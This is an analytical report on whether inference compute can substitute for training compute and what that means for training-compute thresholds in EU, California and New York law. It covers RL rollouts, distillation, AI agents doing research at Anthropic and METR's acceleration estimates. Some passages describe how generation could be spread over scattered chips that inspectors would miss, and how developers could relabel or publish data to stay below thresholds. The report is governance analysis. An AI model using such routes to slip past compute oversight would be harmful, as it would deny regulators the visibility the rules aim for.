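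The token counts also appear to be totals for the whole benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the two groups used at most about 8,000 and 560 tokens per question, while AISI's agents used millions on a single task. Ruiloba Portilla's curves therefore describe fairly short chains of reasoning. He acknowledges that the curves leave out repeated attempts with filtering, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found that inference compute could replace the most training compute.

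### From tokens to compute

A smaller model does less computation for each token it writes, and models trained with less compute are usually smaller. Converting the 14.4 into compute therefore requires an assumption about size. A common one comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They imply that a developer who wants the lowest error from a given amount of training compute should increase parameters and training tokens in roughly equal proportion. Ten times the training compute then goes with √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters:

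ratio of inference compute = ratio of tokens ÷ ratio of sizes = 14.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 4.6

On this assumption, the smaller model reaches the same score with 4.6 times the inference compute of the larger one, or about 0.66 orders of magnitude more. If the models were the same size and differed only in the amount of training data, the ratio would stay at 14.4. Many real pairs fall in between. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ by a factor of nine in training compute but only 1.4 in parameters used per token (3.6 billion and 5.1 billion). In a pair like that, a smaller model generating 14.4 times as many tokens would use about 10 times the inference compute of the larger one.

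These figures leave out the cost of processing earlier text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the cost of a token as approximately:

2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × length of the preceding text

Layers are the network's successive stages, and attention width is the number of values each layer uses to process earlier text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, the two terms are about equal at 100,000 tokens of text. The extra compute is negligible at the lengths in the GPQA comparison, but in a long agent run it could cancel much of the small model's advantage.

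The table uses the Chinchilla assumption to put all the estimates on the same basis, and it ignores the extra compute needed for long texts. It shows how many times more tokens, and how many times more compute, the smaller model needs to match the larger one. The last two columns extrapolate each rate over the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example.

| Estimate | Tokens, for 10 times less training | Compute, for 10 times less training | Tokens, for 1,000 times less training | Compute, for 1,000 times less training |
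|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, corrected | 14 | 4.6 | 3,000 | 94 |
| Ord's example | 22 | 6.8 | 10,000 | 320 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 | 7.9 | 16,000 | 500 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end for most tasks | 32 | 10 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end for most tasks | 320 | 100 | 32 million | 1 million |

Ord's figure of 10,000 belongs in the token column because he compares a model with itself, and running the same model 10,000 times as much takes 10,000 times the compute. Under the Chinchilla assumption, a 10²⁷ model is about 32 times larger than the small model, so running the small model 10,000 times as much uses only about 320 times the compute of one ordinary run of the large one.

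A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests a similar rate. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compares the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the version of Sonnet 3.5 that he assumes was its starting point. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on hard competition maths. It scored only 6 points higher when both models wrote the same number of tokens, and the other 28 points came from writing up to 30 times as many. Longer output accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME. Ruiloba Portilla reports that reasoning models do as well on these three benchmarks as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. If both figures apply to the same models, 30 times the tokens replaced about ten times the training compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training. This slightly overstates the effect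 of inference, because reinforcement learning contributed some of the gain.

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore roughly agree on the rate, even though Ruiloba Portilla concludes that his data weaken Ord's argument. They disagree about whether the rate holds across three orders of magnitude, and the GPQA comparison covers only one.

The compute required would not stop someone who needed only a few answers. Under the Chinchilla laws, a 10²⁴ FLOP model has about 90 billion parameters, and a 1,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer 10,000 times as long would use 10 million tokens and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single A100 at full speed could perform in about 1.6 hours. McFadyen and colleagues gave models budgets of that size in ordinary tests. The developer could produce roughly 550,000 such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. How far this can replace training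 compute depends on whether the small model is still improving after 10 million tokens, and by how much.

### Where the exchange stops

An exchange rate between inference compute and training compute has no meaning for scores above a model's plateau, because more inference compute can't get the model to those scores. METR similarly points out about cost that the spending a model needs to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

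A badly designed test can also make performance appear to plateau. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or steps and poor handling of long records can all have this effect. They deliberately used simple methods, so their results show the least that a larger budget can achieve, and a determined user might do better.

The gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison than the GPQA curves, because OpenAI released them on the same day and each can run at low or high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model generally scored higher at any given token budget. It also tended to gain more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, so giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them. On tau2-bench, which tests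 agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each model's rate of gain comes from only two settings, so the 5.15 figure could easily change with another measurement.

In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the smaller model falls further behind on harder and longer tasks as the budget grows. This suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on those tasks, although he concludes that it replaces training most effectively there. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also finds that the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as a task gets harder. In the model it analyses, inference is the better use of compute when the task is easy enough and the software that scores the answers is good.

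Longer tasks need separate treatment because some of the extra compute goes to doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model's costs at first rise in proportion to the length of the task, much as a human's wages do. Beyond some length, which is greater for more capable models, each further improvement takes disproportionately more compute. Only the compute used beyond the proportional stage makes up for weaker training.

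Inference scaling should work well on problems where correct answers are easy to recognise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 such problems, all conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and significance. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

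For the two conjectures that Astra solved, the choice of model mattered more than the budget. Astra solved one in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, and never needed more than $271. Each of the other models failed on both with $300 to spend. Astra's repeated successes make luck an unlikely explanation, although two successes against none in 68 attempts could easily have been luck. If any other model had been nearly as reliable as Astra on these problems, it would probably have solved at least one.

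Astra's solutions increased more slowly than the spending on it. Its benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and was credited with two solved conjectures. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts that ran to the limit therefore cost $545 to $572. Astra found a third solution on one of these larger budgets, at $405, but they left it out of the score. With further attempts, some on much larger budgets, Astra solved five conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the benchmark run.

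Epoch AI made two to five attempts at each of 56 conjectures that Astra never solved, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time.

These results show limits to what a tenfold increase can do, but they can't rule out Ord's larger factor. Multiplying $300 by 10,000 gives $3 million per conjecture, far more than Epoch AI spent. The models differ in methods and data as well as training compute, so the runs can't be used to calculate how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. Formalising a proof in Lean also uses part of the budget, so a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes formalising it.

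Other people soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 solved conjectures as of 29 October, twelve more than Astra had solved in the September tests. Many of the solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. A different model or a larger effort could therefore solve some of the conjectures that had resisted repeated attempts, but the list can't show which of the two made the difference.

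### How quickly high inference costs fall

Inference that only a government or a large company can afford today may become affordable to many others in a few years. Ord has argued that inference will remain a heavy cost because users pay it on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

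Its main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy. GPT-5.2 reached about the same score in December with 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token became more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about 3. That is equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

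Ruiloba Portilla estimates a much faster rate. He tracked the cheapest available model that could reach each of various scores on a general index of model performance, multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it used. The cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. When he weighted the scores by how precisely he could estimate each trend, the factor rose to 32,000 a year, which he attributes to a single score where the expensive o1 set the starting price. Without that score, the weighted factor is 27. An estimate that changes this much when one score is removed is too unreliable to plan around, and prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as compute.

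If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a task that costs 10,000 times too much today would become affordable in four to six years. But that trend may not continue under a strict cap on training. Some of the savings come from better chips and software, which the cap would not affect. Others come from training small models on the output of larger ones, and those savings would eventually run out if nobody could train larger models. Epoch AI also thinks that models may have a minimum useful size, and that benchmarks overstate the abilities of small models trained in this way.

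A developer under a cap could also design its models for heavy inference from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates the best model size when one compute budget covers both training and multiple attempts at each task. The best choice is consistently a small model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla laws recommend, because each attempt then uses less compute. Developers are already moving in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla size for their training compute. The exchange rates in the table may therefore underestimate what a developer could achieve by planning around a cap.

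Lower costs let an operator approach the plateau sooner but don't raise it. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that buying more inference is often more efficient than buying more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already do with enough inference. It adds that further reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference.

### The margin for a permitted model

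For most tasks that involve some reasoning, the evidence supports inference compute replacing about one order of magnitude of training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁵. Two orders is plausible for multi-step work that can be split into smaller parts, though that estimate rests mainly on a judgement Villalobos and Atkinson made before reasoning models existed. Ord's figure of three orders is credible only where software can check answers with little compute. Even there, Villalobos and Atkinson would expect the smaller model to need at least 100,000 times the inference compute of the larger one, well above the 320 times that Ord's example implies. For questions that depend mostly on knowledge, inference compute may replace almost no training compute.

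These margins are measured from a model that answers briefly. A reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens by default has already used up part of its margin, so a regulator who tests it at that setting will see part of the gain. The remaining risk comes from users who use far more inference compute than the regulator did.

On ordinary reasoning tasks, inference compute alone could use up the tenfold buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested, and on longer tasks it could exceed that buffer. Their expectation that enhancements would not skip several generations of models has proved more accurate. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training compute grows about a hundredfold between successive GPT generations, so a permitted model might gain roughly one generation on suitable tasks.

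Whether that matters for safety depends on which dangerous tasks are suitable. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as a possible case where attempts are easy to check, since an attacker's software can often detect immediately whether one has worked. A model below the threshold could therefore gain the most in cybersecurity, provided that failed attempts don't alert the defenders. Someone designing a pathogen would need laboratory work to test whether a design works, so thousands of extra attempts on a computer would help much less. A limit on training compute that is low enough to allow for gains from inference in biology may therefore be too high for cybersecurity.

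## How running existing models helps to build better ones

Leading developers already use existing models to write solutions that new models learn from and to do some of the research that improves training, so premise 3 is true in its basic form. The premise matters for controls only if the gains are large and a limit on training would not cover the compute used to produce them.

### Attempts in reinforcement learning

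Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training. In each round, the current model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at every task in a batch, and a checker or a scoring model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the next round starts with the new weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers.

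In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization, the software compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute.

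The formula for repeated attempts gives the share of groups that are wasted because every attempt fails. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success, compared with 73% of groups of 64. A developer that can run more inference can therefore train its model on harder tasks, and the model learns to find more often the solutions it once found only by luck.

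Writing the attempts usually takes more time than learning from them. For one task, *RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and weight updates 22%. Generation's share rises with the length of the attempts. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when they could run to 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% at 16,000 tokens. At the low end, Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

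These figures mostly measure time, whereas training-compute thresholds are set in operations. By the rules of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the model is trained once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. *RollPacker*'s figures would then imply that the chips perform operations about a tenth as fast during generation as during updates. During generation, the chips spend much of the time waiting for the weights and the record of each attempt to arrive from memory.

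Generation dominates the operation count only if the developer throws most attempts away. If the model learns from a fraction f of the tokens it generates, then:

total compute ÷ compute for weight updates = 1 + 1/(3f)

The ratio of total compute to the compute used for weight updates is 1.3 if the model learns from everything generated, 4.3 if it learns from a tenth of it, and 34 if it learns from a hundredth. A regulator who counted only the weight updates would undercount the total slightly in the first case and very greatly in the last.

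Generating more output doesn't guarantee a much better model. Ord writes that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4 without a significant improvement in performance, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models. One likely reason is that pre-training corrects the model at every token, while in reinforcement learning an attempt of many thousands of tokens may be marked right or wrong only once, as a whole. The Grok 4 evidence comes from one developer's run, and Ord calls it inconclusive.

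### Scattered and weaker chips

Generation and weight updates need different hardware. Each copy of the model can generate attempts independently, so an operator can add copies wherever chips are available. Weight updates involve every chip in the training cluster at once, and the chips must exchange large amounts of data at each step.

Developers increasingly run generation and training on separate chips. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems in which one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the weights using attempts from a slightly older version of the model. This keeps both groups busy, but the model learns from attempts it might no longer make. Gholipour and colleagues list this lag among the main difficulties because the software has to limit or correct for it.

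Distance adds little to the lag. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line could deliver them in about a minute. *SortedRL* puts one round of generation for a leading model of that size at 15 to 20 minutes. An operator could therefore spread generation over several sites and send each one new weights every round. Each copy of a very large model needs a group of closely connected chips, so the sites would have to be small clusters instead of single machines.

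Weaker chips can also be good enough for running models. Memory speed limits generation, so a chip with half the arithmetic speed but equally fast memory might generate almost as many tokens. It would be much less useful for weight updates, which can be limited by arithmetic speed.

If generation takes 95% of the chip time and moves elsewhere, only about a twentieth of the chips need to be in a tightly connected cluster. Inspectors looking for large training clusters would then miss most of the hardware behind a reinforcement learning run. The technical limit on data exchange that Sastry and colleagues described would have the same weakness, because it would slow the updates but hardly affect generation. Pre-training has no generation stage to move, so inspectors could still find it.

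### Teaching a model its own best answers

A developer can also save what a model writes, known as synthetic data, and use it to train a different model. An earlier version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), explains how. In mathematics or programming, a reasoning model writes large numbers of proofs or programs, software checks them, and the developer keeps the best. For essays, the model might write many drafts, edit each several times, and keep only those that seem original and free of errors. The same model could also go through human writing and discard the weaker documents.

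Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower one. The slower one can be the same model given more inference compute. If it needs 100 attempts to find a good solution, the new model can learn to produce that solution on the first attempt. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 this way, on data from many runs of o1.

The developer can then give the new model a large inference budget, collect its still better answers and train again. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the Google company DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017 without any human games. It worked in a cycle:

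1. A network looks at a position and estimates which moves a strong player would choose and who will win.
2. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using the network's estimates to decide which to explore, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The training software adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winners of the games.
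4. The improved network guides the search in the next 25,000 games.

Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the finished program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games out of four. It scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose its moves without search. The network started with random weights, but by the end it was almost as strong without search as the 2015 version of AlphaGo had been with search (3,144). Through the training cycle, the network had learned much of the skill that search provided. Search still added 2,130 points, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite as a sign of how much inference contributes.

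Almost all the compute went into playing games. In a shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulated continuations per move. At roughly 200 moves per game, the network evaluated about 1.6 × 10¹² positions during play. The weight updates used only 1.4 × 10⁹ positions. Even if each of those took three times as much compute as an evaluation during play, play took several hundred times as much compute as the updates. A regulator who counted only the updates would have greatly underestimated the compute used to develop the program.

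AlphaGo Zero could rely on the rules of Go to settle who won, a major advantage that language models lack. If a scoring model judges answers instead, its errors carry over to the next model. In the earlier example where only one in eleven accepted answers was right, the training set would also include the ten wrong ones. Proof checkers and software tests avoid much of this problem, so iterated distillation should work best in the same fields where inference scaling does. Even there, it stalls once search no longer finds better answers than the model gives unaided.

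Forethought's paper distinguishes two outcomes for governance. If developers use synthetic data only to make up for a shortage of human text, pre-training can resume its growth, and controls on training compute apply as before. Repeated amplification and distillation could instead produce explosive growth in capability. AlphaGo Zero is evidence that this cycle can greatly improve capability in a game with fixed rules. It is uncertain how much the cycle can improve capability in open-ended work, and o3 is at most one step of it.

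### Learning from another company's model

The stronger model may belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

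The accusations grew in the autumn. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. Two days later, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, and said the exchanges had helped to train Alibaba's Qwen models. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' private reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for this.

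Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, the US broadcaster VOA reports. The exchange counts come from Anthropic, and they don't measure how much a model improved by training on those exchanges. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have a nearer-term effect on some Chinese developers because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases. He expects limits on computing power to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

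A rough calculation supports Chan's distinction. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 150 billion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on them once would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of the compute needed to pre-train the model in the first section's example. The developer still needs a capable pre-trained model to start from, but the distillation would add little to the compute counted toward a threshold. The inference took place on the American company's chips, so it would not appear as computation in the developer's own records.

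A company can also use attempts to transfer skills from one of its models to another. Developers normally discard the attempts after each round of reinforcement learning and keep only the updated weights. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates whether the attempts contain what the model learned. To the extent that they do, someone with a saved collection could reproduce the gains of an expensive run without paying to generate the attempts again.

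### Models that do the research

Inference can also improve training methods. Agents write training code, look for errors, run experiments and analyse the results. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work the company's own models do. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

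Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of it was fully autonomous. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Running thirty thousand agents may not require an exceptionally large cluster. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, together they write 1.5 million tokens per second, which 1,000 A100s could in theory produce with a 100-billion-parameter model. Real systems are much slower than the theoretical limit, agents read far more than they write, and Anthropic's best models may be larger. But even 10,000 or 20,000 chips would be a modest number for a frontier developer.

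Anthropic's index measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. In September, the company had not yet found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the document Anthropic released with Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

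METR, a non-profit, had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number is very uncertain.

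The doubling is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR gives a wider plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. However, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

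Staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and even if the answers were accurate, a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees. If a fraction s of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the overall gain is:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/12)

Speeding up about half of the work would give a gain of 1.9, and even infinitely fast help with that half would raise the gain only to about 2.1. The rest of the work might include decisions that only senior researchers can make or experiments that take days to run. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply to METR's report in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important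 contributions to training on its own.

A test of AI models doing research without human help supports the same conclusion. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work on a version that was already highly optimised, with up to $10,000 each for computing and other costs. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions, although $10,000 of human work should have produced a speedup of about 4%. The test provides little evidence about agents that work alongside people, and the models at Anthropic in October were newer than those tested.

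It is harder to say whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, works through simple models of how AI might accelerate AI research (METR, 2026). In any such model, better AI speeds up research, but the remaining ideas may become harder to find and experiments may run short of compute. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic within the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

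Outsiders may also learn of such gains late. Anthropic had not released the models behind the recent acceleration. A rule that applies when a company puts a model on the market would not cover the earlier period when that model is already helping to build its successor.

### Counting generation as training

Generated data still adds to a model's capability mostly through training, so a regulator can cover much of the inference that produces the data by counting its compute toward a training threshold. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning fit this approach easily because the developer generates them to produce a particular model, much like the synthetic data that the AI Act's explanatory passage already counts.

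A training cap that counts only weight updates would leave a large gap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²³. The developer then spends 10²⁵ FLOP running that model to write and select data, and another 8 × 10²³ training a second model from scratch. Each training run is below the cap, but together with the inference they use more than ten times that amount. If the rule also counted the inference toward the second model's total, the developer would be far over the cap.

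Some inference is harder to classify as either training or ordinary use. A company that answers programming questions for customers might later train on the solutions that passed their tests. If the rule counts all customer traffic, ordinary use will push large developers over the threshold, but if it counts only the text that enters the training set, it will miss the rejected answers, which took just as much compute to generate. Even a clear rule would depend on the developer's own records, because the chips that generate training data look much like the ones that serve customers.

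Distillation from another company's model raises a different problem, because the computation happens elsewhere and the developer may know only how many tokens it received. A cap that binds everyone would still limit the damage, since copying mostly helps weaker developers catch up, and the best model they could copy would also have to comply with the cap. The cap would be much less effective if models trained before it took effect remained available as teachers, because a developer could then distil from a model that nobody could lawfully train again.

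No way of counting compute solves the problem of agents doing research that improves training. An agent's improvement to a training program may help every later model, so there is no sensible way to attribute the agent's tokens to one of them. The experiments can be counted, but many are small training runs far below any threshold. A cap would still limit the final model's compute, but each permitted operation would yield more capability.

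Human research already makes training-compute thresholds less effective over time. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. After about two years at a factor of 3, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that had needed 10²⁵. If AI doubled the pace of that research, this would take about one year, and a regulator who had planned to lower the threshold every two years would have to lower it every year to keep the same level of capability out of reach. The actual rate under a strict cap would probably be lower, because researchers couldn't test their ideas at the largest scale.

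## Laws that set their thresholds by training compute

The EU, California and New York identify frontier models by training compute, as a US executive order did until 2025. None of these rules limits how much compute anyone may use to run a model, so premise 4 holds under them for ordinary users. But EU law counts the inference that a developer uses to make training data, and it lets regulators act against a highly capable model even if its compute is below the threshold.

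### What the thresholds trigger

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that this year's amendments to the Act kept the threshold.

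A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that providers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts and keep tracking it if the estimate is below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

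California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and it bases no duty on the amount of inference a model uses. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53, with the same compute and revenue figures but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

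The US executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. It had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs and a less well-known one for hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The order was aimed at clusters that could train AI, but a cluster's theoretical speed is the same whatever job it runs, so the rule would probably have applied to some very large inference clusters too.

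*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, describes the EU and US thresholds as not addressing inference. This is correct for the compute used to answer users, but too broad for the EU, where the origin of a model's training data can determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

### Counting generated data

Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion parameters write 20 trillion tokens of worked solutions and keeps the best tenth. It then pre-trains a new model of the same size on those 2 trillion tokens and another 11.3 trillion tokens of human text. By the usual rules of thumb:

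generating the data: 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

pre-training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.33 × 10¹³ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training alone is 20% below the EU threshold. With the generated data, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is 20% above it.

Under the Act's *Recital 111*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the threshold covers computation on all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Under the guidelines, a provider must count all the compute used to generate data that isn't publicly accessible, including compute for samples it discarded. In the Commission's view, this model therefore crosses the threshold. It wouldn't if only the tokens the developer kept were counted, because the total would then be 8.4 × 10²⁴.

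The result changes if the developer spends the same 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on something else:

| Use of the other 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Total that counts | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training data, including rejected samples | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training data that anyone can obtain | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Failed data experiments whose results the developer discards | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
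| Evaluations and safety tests | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training a separate scoring model | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Answering customers after release | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |

The guidelines don't list reinforcement learning attempts by name, but the attempts are unpublished data that the model learns from, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Some of these distinctions would be hard to enforce. The Commission exempts generated data that is public because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer just above the threshold could therefore fall below it by publishing its generated data, although its competitors could then use the data too. Rejected samples are also hard to distinguish from failed experiments. If the developer generates ten equal batches and trains on one, it might describe the other nine as failed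 experiments and leave out 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The guidelines also exempt compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into better training techniques. They don't mention lessons learnt by AI agents, which now do a large part of this research at some companies. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover the agents' work, so the general rule might count that compute toward the total, though it is hard to attribute to any one model. The Commission expects to revise its list of exemptions as the technology changes, and it will probably need to revise this one.

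Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower rule, which would count the compute used to generate data only if the data depended on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself did. They would exclude data that a developer could store and reuse for other models, arguing that it resembles an ordinary dataset and that its compute is hard to attribute. The developer in the example would then stay at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Oddly, the Commission's broader rule counts the same 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in full toward every model that trains on the data, but it prevents a developer from keeping a model under the threshold by moving work from the training run to data preparation.

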